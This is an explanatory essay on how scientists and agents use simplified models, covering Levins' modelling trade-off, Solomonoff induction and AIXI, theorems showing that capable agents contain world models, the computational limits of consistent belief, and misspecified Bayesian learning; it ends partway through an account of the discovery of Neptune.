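- Physicists who moved into ecology tended to give up realism. They used general equations for predators and prey that ignored delays and crowding, as a physicist ignores friction.
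- Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models predicted only whether one quantity would be larger than another, for example in the tropics compared with cooler regions.

A model's result might depend on how it simplifies the problem. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trusting the results they share.

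His example is the claim that uncertain environments favour species that tolerate a wide range of conditions. Suppose a plant that specialises in wet ground leaves 2 offspring in wet conditions and 0.1 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves 1.2 in either. If six in ten patches of ground are wet every year, the specialist averages 1.24 offspring, slightly more than the generalist. If instead all the ground is wet in six years out of ten and dry in the other four, the growth rates multiply from year to year. After ten years the specialist population has shrunk to 2⁶ × 0.1⁴, or less than 1 per cent of its original size, while the generalist population has grown to about six times its original size.

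Levins reached the same conclusion with a second model, in which a species spreads a fixed amount of tolerance over a continuous range of conditions. In both models he assumed that evolution moves towards the best outcome and left out genetics, so both might have contained the same mistake. He therefore added a third model with one gene in two versions, and it gave the same result.

Levins also gave an example of a claim that fails this kind of test, namely that species with a higher growth rate have smaller average populations. He thought it followed from the standard equation for a population *x* with growth rate *r* in a habitat that can support *K* individuals:

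d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*

Levins argued that a higher *r* speeds up the crash of an overcrowded population as well as the growth of a sparse one, an effect nobody had intended when defining *r*. The claim is even more fragile than he suggested, because if only *K* fluctuates, this equation gives a larger average population for a higher *r*. He also pointed out that adding predators can reverse his result. If they remove a fixed proportion *p* of the population per unit of time, the steady population at constant *K* becomes *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which rises with *r*.

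### Criticism of the trade-off

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that Levins had never defined his three qualities. They proposed definitions and showed that a model can sometimes improve in all three at once, for instance when a simpler model is a special case of a fuller one.

Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that he had never denied this. A poor model can improve in every way, but as models get better, such improvements become harder to find, and eventually more of one quality means less of another. He also argued that extra detail can make a model less realistic. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is reasonable, but one that lists only zinc and magnesium wrongly implies that nitrogen does not matter.

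This answers the objection to the word "maximise" but does not prove that the trade-off exists. Levins put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a single model could be best in every respect. He also refused to define his terms precisely, which makes his claim hard to test.

Levins claimed in both 1966 and 1993 that no model could maximise all three qualities. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, says he claimed only that such a model would be unmanageable. This misreports what Levins wrote, but it describes his reasons for the trade-off well, since they concern what people can measure, solve and understand.

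*The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* (Rice, 2025) describes a practical conflict between wanting a model that scientists can build and test with the data they have and wanting one that applies widely. Progress towards one aim tends to make the other harder, though not impossible, to achieve. For example, a cook who measures how much heat one pan loses on one stove can predict cooking times for that pan very accurately, but the measurements are little use in other kitchens.

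### Will one model replace the many?

Some cases suggest that having many models is a temporary stage. Physicists found out why particles in a nucleus can behave both like a liquid and like independent bodies. Bernstein's more accurate quantum calculation corrected the earlier account of silicon. Where two models disagree about what particles do, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and scientists can reasonably expect to find out which. Cartwright, who doubts that a single set of laws underlies the many models, would expect them to succeed less often.

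Other differences come from what people want to know. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023) gives the example of a star. An astrophysicist studying how it changes over billions of years can treat it as a perfect sphere, but one using sound waves to study its internal structure often cannot. The two don't disagree about the star, and a better theory of stars would not make the sphere useless. Levins likewise considered the conflict between models permanent, but said it was "about method, not nature".

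Faster computers have weakened one of his reasons, since solving a hundred equations is now often easy. They help less with constants that take a lifetime to measure, or with answers too complicated to understand. American Scientist makes a similar point about ocean waves. Even if someone could simulate every molecule of the sea, it would be hard to tell from the results what produces each type of wave.

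The permanent reading is therefore stronger for models that serve different purposes, and the temporary reading is stronger for models that contradict each other about the facts. Someone with a perfect molecular simulation of a pan of water would still find the heat-capacity formula useful when buying a stove, because they can see from it immediately that doubling the power halves the heating time.

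## Theorems on what an agent's model must contain

An agent with unlimited computing power could run every possible model at once and trust each one according to how accurate it has been, so it would not have to choose between a molecular model of a pan of water and the heat-capacity formula. Ray Solomonoff published a rule for doing this in 1964. Later theorems concern what limited agents must know to reach their goals.

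### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff treated everything an agent observes as a string of binary digits, and every computer program that predicts such strings as a hypothesis. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the starting weight. His predictor takes a weighted average of the programs' predictions, and programs lose weight when they predict badly.

Suppose the digits so far are 010101. One program prints "01" forever, and another prints 010101 followed by endless ones. Both fit the data. If the first program takes 20 bits and the second takes 30, the first has 1,024 times the weight. Counting only these two programs, the odds are about a thousand to one that the next digit is 0.

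Hypotheses can also involve chance. Let μₜ be the true probability that digit *t* is a 1, and let *M*ₜ be the predictor's probability. If the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities is *K* bits long, then on average

Σ (*M*ₜ − μₜ)² ≤ (ln 2/2) *K* ≈ 0.35 *K*

The sum runs over every digit the agent will ever see. If *K* is 10,000, the total is at most about 3,500. Each error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the agent can make fewer than 350,000 such errors, however long it keeps watching. A phone's video camera records 350,000 digits in less than a second.

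The reason is easiest to see when the true program involves no chance. Before any digits arrive, the predictor gives the true string a probability of at least 2^(−*K*), because the true program alone contributes that much. This probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor gives each correct digit in turn. Each time it gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most *K* times.

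Physics would get a high weight under this rule if its laws can be written as a short program. The equations of the Core Theory fit on one page and use roughly two dozen measured constants. A program that lists a million observed binary digits is about a million bits long. A 10,000-bit program that calculated the same digits from physical laws would start with 2^990,000 times the weight, and it could also predict the next digit. It would run slowly, but the weights ignore running time.

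Nobody knows how long such a program would be. If the universe's starting state is complicated, the program has to include it or spread probability over the alternatives, and either choice increases the number of bits needed to encode the data.

### AIXI, and why nobody can run it

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter added actions to Solomonoff's rule and called the resulting agent AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations, each with a number called a reward. AIXI gives every plan π the score

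*V*(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) *R*(π, *q*)

where *q* runs over all programs that fit the history so far, and *R*(π, *q*) is the total reward the plan would earn if *q* were the true world. It then takes the first step of the plan with the highest score.

The choice of programming language matters little for prediction in the long run, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. It can matter far more for action. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that in some languages AIXI gives great weight to a world that punishes every action but one, so it never tries the other actions and never learns that they would go unpunished.

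No computer can carry out either method exactly. Exact prediction requires knowing which programs will print another digit, and some run forever without printing one. Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no procedure can identify all the programs that do this. A computer can approximate the weights by running more and more programs for longer, but nobody can tell in general how close the approximation is.

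Even a version of AIXI restricted to 400-bit programs would be infeasible to run, because there are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ such programs, more than the number of operations that Lloyd calculated the universe could have performed so far. AIXI also has no true hypothesis about a world that contains AIXI, because it is uncomputable and considers only computable hypotheses.

### What a physical description leaves out

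Solomonoff's predictor tests hypotheses against the digits the agent receives. A program that calculates only the motion of particles doesn't output those digits. To count as a hypothesis, it needs an extra part that finds the agent's camera among the particles and converts their state into the digits of the camera's picture.

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, build this link into their definition of a world model. Along with the states of the world and the way they change, the model must include

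*p*(*y* | *s*, *a*)

which is the chance of each observation *y* when the world is in state *s* and the agent takes action *a*. Two agents in the same world can therefore need different models, because one has eyes and the other has only a thermometer.

The agent also has to know where it is. Someone who wakes up in a hotel with a hundred identical rooms can have a perfect plan of the building and still not know which way to turn for the stairs. Specifying one cubic metre of the observable universe and one second of its history takes about 330 bits.

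A list of particle positions also leaves out goals. It does not indicate which arrangements count as a hot cup of tea, just as it does not indicate which count as checkmate. An agent that wants tea must be able to tell from its model whether there will be any. AIXI avoids this problem only because it receives its rewards directly as numbers.

These additions can make physics a poor hypothesis for an agent with little data. Suppose an agent observes only a thermometer in a pan. A program based on the heat-capacity formula might take 300 bits, while one that specifies the physical laws and the agent's location might take 10,330. Physics then starts with 2^10,030 times less weight than the formula. If physics predicts each reading better by a hundredth of a bit, the two weights become equal after about a million readings.

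### The good regulator theorem

An agent that can run neither program might get by with no model at all. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", whose theorem seemed to rule this out. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does.

Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by the entropy of outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. They proved that the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy always takes the same action in a given state of the system. They called this rule from states to actions a model of the system.

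*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the rule can be the same action every time. In a room at a constant 20 °C, a regulator that controls the gas supply to a stove can keep the water on it at 20 °C by always shutting off the gas, whatever the cook does with the knob. The water's temperature then has zero entropy, so this is a perfect regulator by Conant and Ashby's standard. Yet it contains no information about the cook, the knob or the water.

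The objection refutes the slogan, but the theorem itself is correct. A regulator with one fixed purpose may find an action that works in every case. In 2021 John Wentworth, whose criticism Richens and colleagues cite, repaired the argument. In his version, the regulator must store its observations before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If the set of tasks is rich enough, the regulator has to keep everything its observations imply about the system.

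### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues also rely on variety of goals. They prove that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must contain an accurate model of the world, whatever its design or training. They were responding to a debate in robotics, where Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal model.

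In their setting, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. These probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and an agent may have a choice of sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine by a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

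The *failure rate*, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would deal with the machine 80 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small set of these goals.

Let *P* be any one of the transition probabilities. Someone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

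|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the right-hand side is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between 0.425 and 0.575. Halving the error requires goals about four times as deep.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

Suppose a robot has a stove whose burner lights on 30 per cent of attempts. We ask it to try ten times and let it choose between two goals. If it first raises its left arm, its goal is for the burner to light at most *k* times. If it first raises its right arm, its goal is more than *k* times.

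| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right arm |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right arm |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left arm |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

The best possible robot switches arms at *k* = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives 0.3, which is the burner's true probability. An observer can therefore work out this probability from the robot's choices alone, without looking inside the robot or questioning it.

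A robot with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because raising the wrong arm at *k* = 2 or *k* = 3 would reduce its chance of success by more than a tenth. With δ = 0.5 it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. Each attempt takes two steps, going to the stove to turn the knob and then getting the required result. The robot raises an arm only once, which adds one step, so a goal of depth 101 allows 50 attempts.

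The theorem allows large relative errors about rare events. If the burner explodes once in a thousand attempts, the error at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. A robot that treats explosions as impossible could still meet the standard. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of the true probability would require goals about 220,000 steps deep.

The theorem does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. Suppose a robot has two burners and wants one of them lit at the next step. It only has to know which is more likely to light. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 90 and 60 per cent or 10 and 5 per cent, so its choice does not reveal the numbers. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is optimal for all such goals need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability.

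Probabilities matter for longer goals because the agent has to weigh combinations of events. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that quite simple combinations are enough to estimate the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a burner lights with probability 0.3, and the best possible robot can bet on it either lighting on a single attempt or failing three times in a row. The robot chooses the three failures, which are more likely (34 per cent). If the alternative is four failures in a row, it chooses the single success. These two choices show that the burner's probability of lighting is between 0.276 and 0.318.

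Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent with δ of one half could always toss a coin to choose between the left and right arm, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

### How strong the assumption is

The theorem is less surprising given the goals it uses. Choosing an arm amounts to answering a question about probability, and Cifuentes points out that the agent does its only real reasoning at that first step. Assuming that an agent answers all such questions well is close to assuming that it knows the probabilities. The result of Richens and colleagues is still useful because it shows that we can assume competence at a set of tasks instead of assuming anything about how the agent thinks.

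They also tested agents that break the assumption, training them on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee for them. But their average failure rate was low, and the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is uniformly good. They prove that an imperfect agent that follows fixed rules and remembers nothing cannot keep one failure rate at every depth. Small shortfalls can multiply, so if an agent achieves some step 99 per cent as often as the best agent would, and a goal requires that step 69 times in a row, it achieves the goal only about half as often. The formula from Richens and colleagues still holds at any depth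 where the agent meets the standard, but for such agents nobody can fix δ and then make the error as small as they like by increasing *n*.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. On a shopping website, for example, success may depend on logging in correctly, while a mistaken belief about the help pages does no harm. They test an agent with goals that depend only on the transition in question, such as making it happen exactly *r* times or exactly *r* + 1 times. If the agent passes, the error is at most

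(1/(2(*n* + 1))) × 1/(1 − 2δ) + (δ/(1 − 2δ)) × *P*(1 − *P*)

where *n* is now the number of attempts. For 50 attempts, *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.044, compared with 0.075 from the formula of Richens and colleagues. However, the part that depends on *P* does not shrink with more attempts, so the error limit never falls below 0.031 in this example. The test also checks the agent's answers against the true probability, so it is better suited to examining an agent in a known environment than to learning about an unknown one.

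None of these proofs shows that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's choices contain the information. A robot could follow a huge table of instructions that someone else worked out, and an observer could still recover the burner's probability from the table.

The recovered model can also leave out causes. If a kettle starts to steam and whistle within the same step, the transition probabilities can be identical whether the steam drives the whistle or the whistle drives the steam. A robot that only pursues goals in this kitchen can ignore the difference, but it matters if the robot must cope when somebody blocks the whistle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones.

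### Accuracy about what the goals mention

The states in the theorem need not describe the physical world in full detail. In the stove example they can be "lit" and "unlit", as long as the present state and the robot's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The robot's choices then reveal how often turning the knob lights the burner, but nothing about gas molecules.

Applying the theorem to the molecules, with each exact arrangement treated as a separate state, would require the robot to succeed at goals such as restoring every molecule to the same arrangement 50 times. No person or machine comes close to that, so the theorem gives no reason to think that capable agents carry models of particles.

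Cifuentes considers an extreme case in which every state of the world looks the same to the agent. The theorem still applies if the agent's goals refer to the hidden states. The robot must know the burner's probability to choose the right arm, even though it will never find out whether it succeeded. But an agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe can be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states. It remains an open problem which transition probabilities an observer could recover in less extreme cases of this kind.

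Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly how much a model can get wrong without affecting a given use. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards. Such an agent often plans by giving each state a value, meaning the total reward it expects from there on. It calculates the value of a state *s* from the values of the states that could follow:

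new value of *s* = expected immediate reward + γ × average value of the next state

Here γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The average depends on the model's transition probabilities and on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they give the same result in this calculation for every policy and value function in the set.

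A robot heats a pan of water while a radio plays. After five minutes there is a 90 per cent chance that the water has boiled and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that the radio is playing music. A faulty model gives the correct chance of boiling but predicts music every time. If boiling is worth 10 points and music nothing, the faulty model still gives the true average value of 9, so the fault is harmless. If music is worth 10 points and boiling nothing, the true average is 5 but the faulty model gives 10.

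Each additional policy or value function can rule out more models. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Under Grimm and colleagues' formula, a model that must work for 5 suitably different policies and 10 different value functions has at most 1,000 left to vary. With 20 value functions, it has none left to vary, so it must match the true probabilities.

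They also show that fitting a model as closely as possible to observed transitions can be a mistake when the agent has limited memory. The model that fits best overall may use that memory for the radio and get the water slightly wrong, even though another model of the same size could get the water exactly right.

Real agents do not need every conceivable value function. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require only that a model give the correct long-run value for each policy under the agent's actual rewards. Many models can pass this test, even when it covers every possible policy. A model that passes for every policy can represent the radio as behaving in any way, provided the radio does not affect the rewards, and planning with that model still leads to the best policy in the real world.

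This freedom disappears when the rewards vary enough. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Richens, 2026) proves that an agent trained to estimate values for a sufficiently rich set of rewards encodes one accurate world model, even if nobody trained it to predict the next state. Each reward gives an equation relating the agent's values to the unknown transition probabilities, and with enough different equations there is only one solution. For example, an agent that might receive any goal in a kitchen has to model the radio, which an agent that only boils water can ignore.

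### A robot that handles cards

An agent's senses also limit what it needs to model. Rosas and colleagues, who study how to build simulated worlds for testing AI systems, note that testing a simple robot doesn't require simulating the quantum dynamics of the whole planet. Such a simulation would include places the robot cannot reach and details it cannot detect. In principle, a much smaller model could return the same observations with the same probabilities for every sequence of actions, and then the robot could not tell it from the full one, however clever it was.

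Their example is a robot with 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. The cards have 13! possible orders, or about 6.2 billion, so a model that tracks the deck itself needs that many states.

A model that tracks what the robot has seen needs far fewer states. Suppose seven cards are red and six are black, and the robot has seen three red cards and one black since the last shuffle. Four of the nine unseen cards are red, so the next card is red with probability 4/9. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the robot needs to track only how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² = 169 states.

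That is enough only for the first pass through the deck. After that, the robot can predict every colour with certainty, but only if it remembers their order. Remembering the order takes at most 16,383 states, still about 380,000 times fewer than 6.2 billion.

The general method groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions for every course of action the agent might take next. Rosas and colleagues show that this gives the smallest model that uses only information from the past, and that merging equivalent states reduces any other such model to it. Two robots with the same sensors and actions could explain the colours in completely different ways, but their predictive models would match once simplified.

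Sometimes an even smaller model exists, but it may assign negative "probabilities" to its internal states. Its final predictions are still correct because the negative numbers cancel, but nobody can simulate the states or say what they mean. Tracing the causes of a bad outcome requires a different kind of model, one that can be run backwards. The card model can't be, because shuffling destroys the record of the earlier order. It could be if the robot moved the bottom card to the top instead of shuffling.

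Better eyesight would make the robot's predictive model larger, but a narrow goal could shrink it. If the robot could read every card, it would need about 10.7 billion states to predict all of them, with 6.2 billion for orders it knows completely and the rest for orders it has seen only in part since the last shuffle. If its only goal were to get the deck's single ace on top, it would just have to remember where the ace is or, until the ace turns up, how many other cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which takes about 25 states.

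## Why a limited agent keeps several models and revises them

The card robot can manage with a small model because its senses and goals never change. A person has a vast number of beliefs, about everything from stoves to relatives, and rarely knows which ones they will need for their next decision. They may be unable to combine all these beliefs into a single consistent model, because just checking that no part contradicts another can take an infeasible amount of computation.

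### The cost of consistency

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Cherniak (1988) estimated how much computation an agent would need to check its beliefs for consistency with a truth table. The table lists every combination of true and false for the basic propositions, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes them all true. Each extra proposition doubles the number of lines.

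Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10²³ lines per second. If it had been running since the Big Bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. It would not have finished the table for 138 independent propositions, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Lloyd's limit for the whole universe is 10¹²⁰ operations. If each operation checked one line, that would be enough for only 398 propositions. Cherniak roughly estimated that a human mind holds three million items, including words, memories and motor skills.

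A truth table is a slow method, though. Suppose an agent has 140 propositions in 20 groups of seven, and no belief links one group to another. It can check each group separately, which takes 20 × 128 = 2,560 lines instead of more than 10⁴². Programs that exploit such structure routinely check many thousands of propositions.

Nobody has found a fast way to check every set of beliefs for consistency, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their doubt rests on a conjecture called P ≠ NP, which is often regarded as the most fundamental in its field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. It implies that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Consistency checking is among the hardest problems of this kind, so if the conjecture is true, no fast method can work for every set of beliefs.

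Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argued that human memory has to be divided into compartments. People can think about only about six items at once, and their long-term memory is too large to search completely each time they make a decision. Grouping beliefs by subject speeds up the search, but people then miss connections between groups.

At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing there. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release a substance that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they remembered the spots as a kind of laboratory contamination, separately from their theory of bacterial growth.

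Larger memory compartments would reveal more connections between beliefs but take longer to search. Cherniak concludes that any workable memory will miss some inferences, although he does not claim that people divide their memories in the best possible way. He also defends holding the belief "at least some of my beliefs are false". Adding it guarantees that a person's beliefs cannot all be true, but people have so many beliefs that some are almost certainly false already.

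### When structure and approximation help

Degrees of belief are harder still to keep consistent. A complete list of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no questions has 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion. A *Bayesian network* shortens the list by recording only which variables directly influence which others. Suppose the questions are whether it will rain on each of the next 30 days, and that each day's weather depends directly only on the previous day's. The network then needs 59 numbers, one for the first day and two for each of the others. A computer can find the chance of rain on the last day by working forward one day at a time.

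Many networks have more complicated connections than this. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is at least as hard as checking consistency. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) relates the difficulty to *treewidth*, roughly the number of variables a computer has to consider together. A chain has a treewidth of 1, and a square grid of 100 variables has a treewidth of 10.

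Standard methods take time that grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the number of variables. For yes-or-no variables on the grid, they need a few hundred thousand operations, while the full list has 10³⁰ entries. Kwisthout and colleagues prove that, if a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP is true, no method can efficiently handle arbitrary networks of ever larger treewidth. *Exact and approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) therefore recommends estimating the treewidth before giving up on an exact answer.

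Approximate methods, like exact ones, work well only on problems with a suitable structure. For example, a doctor's computer could generate a million imaginary patients from a network, keep those with a given set of symptoms, and count how many have a certain disease. But if only one patient in a million has those symptoms, the computer will on average have one case to count. Better methods exist, but Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that approximating by sampling is also intractable in general.

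### Small worlds

Another way to make decisions more manageable is to leave most of the world out of the model. The statistician Leonard Savage recommended this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a founding work of modern decision theory. Taken literally, his theory would require people to choose a plan for their whole lives in light of everything that might happen, which he thought ridiculous. He proposed applying it instead to *small worlds*, simplified descriptions of a decision that leave out most distinctions.

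In Savage's best-known example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Suppose each egg in the finished omelette adds one point and washing a saucer subtracts 0.2 points.

| Action | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 6 | 0 |
| Break it into a saucer first | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Throw it away | 5 | 5 |

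The bowl is best if the chance of a rotten egg is below 4 per cent, and the saucer is best between 4 and 80 per cent. This small world has only two states, and "a six-egg omelette" counts as a final result. In a larger world, the omelette's value depends on facts such as whether a guest is allergic to eggs. Savage thought that choosing a good small world took judgement and experience, and he could not give general rules for it.

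Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, asks what justifies using probability and decision theory in a small world, when the usual justifications assume that all of an agent's beliefs are coherent. In her answer, a forecaster wants to average the predictions of many models, weighting each model by its probability given the data, but cannot compute this average and can look at only two models at a time.

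In each round, the forecaster makes a prediction with the current model and picks another model at random. For each of the two models, they multiply its starting probability by the probability it assigned to everything that has happened so far, and they keep the model with the higher result. Suppose the two models started out equally probable, the current one puts the chance of rain each day at 50 per cent, the other puts it at 70 per cent, and it rains on eight days out of ten. That sequence has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, under the current model and 0.7⁸ × 0.3², or about 0.005, under the other, so the forecaster switches.

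Laskey proves that if a finite set of models contains a correct one, and the search keeps returning to every model, the forecasts will eventually match the correct model's, and therefore also the average that the forecaster could not compute. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this will take. A forecaster who mostly tries small changes to the current model may keep a poor model through many surprises and then suddenly switch to a very different one. Laskey compares this to Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions.

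Laskey's forecaster has to remember all the past data, because each new model must account for them. She also considers a forgetful forecaster, who compares two models only on data from a trial period. This forecaster never settles permanently on one model, since an unlucky trial can always make a wrong model look better than the right one. Longer trials make such mistakes rarer, but the forecaster then takes longer to replace a bad starting model.

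### When every hypothesis is false

Laskey's theorem applies only if the set of models includes a correct one. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that an agent inside the world usually cannot count on having such a model. In their example, Alexei plays a video game and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she acts in, so she is too small to store an accurate, detailed model of it.

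Emmy's situation is a problem for Bayesian learning, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability and adjusts these probabilities as data arrive. If no accurate hypothesis fits in her head, her model is *misspecified*, meaning that none of her hypotheses is true.

Suppose an agent watches someone toss a fair coin, but considers only two hypotheses. Under A, the chance of heads is 2/3. Under B, it is 1/3. The agent starts by treating A and B as equally likely. Heads is twice as likely under A as under B, so each head doubles the odds in favour of A, and each tail halves them. After *h* heads and *t* tails,

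ln(odds in favour of A) = (*h* − *t*) ln 2

Each toss is therefore equally likely to move the logarithm of the odds up or down by ln 2, or about 0.69. The logarithm follows a *random walk*, and after *n* tosses it is typically about √*n* steps from where it started. After 100 tosses, heads or tails might well be ahead by ten, which gives odds of 1,024 to one. After 10,000 tosses, the agent has about a 94 per cent chance of being more than 99 per cent sure of one of its two false hypotheses.

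This confidence does not last, because a random walk of this kind keeps returning to its starting point and eventually passes any given distance on both sides. The agent becomes nearly certain of A, later nearly certain of B, and so on forever, with larger swings as it gathers more data.

Demski and Garrabrant list endless swings between hypotheses as one thing that can go wrong when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. The agent's probabilities may also fail to match how often things happen, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be badly wrong. Even so, its predictions are guaranteed never to be much worse overall than those of its best hypothesis. In the coin example, the agent always gives the full sequence of tosses at least half the probability that A gives it, and at least half the probability that B does.

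That guarantee is of little use when both hypotheses are bad. While the agent is nearly certain of A, it will pay £6 for a ticket that wins £10 if the next toss is heads, losing £1 per ticket on average.

Bayesian learning compares hypotheses only with one another, so the agent needs a separate check to discover that both of its hypotheses are wrong. Hypothesis A predicts about 6,667 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 47. Because the coin is fair, the agent will see about 5,000, which is 35 standard deviations below the prediction. If it then adds the hypothesis that the coin is fair and reruns the update on its records, that hypothesis will end up with nearly all the weight. Even with a starting weight of one in a million, it would typically outweigh the other two within a few hundred tosses.

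The swings go on forever only because the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If the coin landed heads 51 per cent of the time, the agent would eventually become permanently convinced that the figure was 67 per cent.

Some misspecified models still lead to the right answer. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) cites theorems describing cases where an agent's beliefs concentrate on the true value despite the misspecification. For example, a cook who wrongly assumes that a thermometer's errors follow a bell curve can still find the right temperature by averaging many readings, as long as the thermometer does not tend to read too high or too low.

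Even if Emmy knew the laws and starting state of her world, she might be able to work out their consequences only roughly. If she cannot calculate how probable a hypothesis makes her latest observation, she cannot tell how much to believe it. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty* and describe an early attempt to deal with it, logical induction, which requires beliefs to withstand only bets that someone could work out quickly.

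### Tracking a big world

In 2024 the computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the name *big world hypothesis* to the idea that, in many problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent cannot represent the best solution however much data it collects. It should therefore keep adjusting an approximate solution to its current circumstances rather than expect to converge on a final one. Researchers call this *tracking*.

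Tracking can help even when the rules of the world never change. Suppose a lorry alternates between lowland and mountain stretches of 100 bends each. Ice covers 10 per cent of the lowland bends and 90 per cent of the mountain bends. A warning device estimates the chance that the next bend is icy, but it can store only one number and cannot tell which region it is in.

If the device averages everything it has seen, its estimate will settle at 50 per cent and always be wrong by 40 percentage points. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result (0 for a clear bend, 100 per cent for an icy one), it adapts to each region within a few dozen bends. This reduces the average squared error by about three quarters. A device that could store two numbers and recognise mountains would do better, and it could eventually stop learning.

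Tracking also has a drawback when conditions don't change. If the lorry stayed in the lowlands, the adjusting device would keep reacting to chance runs of icy bends, and its estimate would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, while a plain average would get closer and closer to 10 per cent. Similarly, a cook can settle on a figure for the heat capacity of water and keep adjusting their expectations of food prices.

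The big world hypothesis is false for some problems agents face, such as noughts and crosses. Faster computers may not make the hypothesis obsolete, because much of an agent's environment consists of other agents, whose computers also get faster. Laskey suggests that her forgetful forecaster might do better than the one who remembers everything if the world changes slowly and the correct model is missing from the set of models.

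### A new planet and a new theory of gravity

Some errors are too systematic to fix with small adjustments. An agent may then have to decide whether its model is missing an object or has the wrong laws. Astronomers faced this choice twice in the nineteenth century.

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws and the known planets. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, suspected that the law of gravity might not hold so far from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and each calculated where it should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at the position Le Verrier had sent him and found Neptune within one degree of it.

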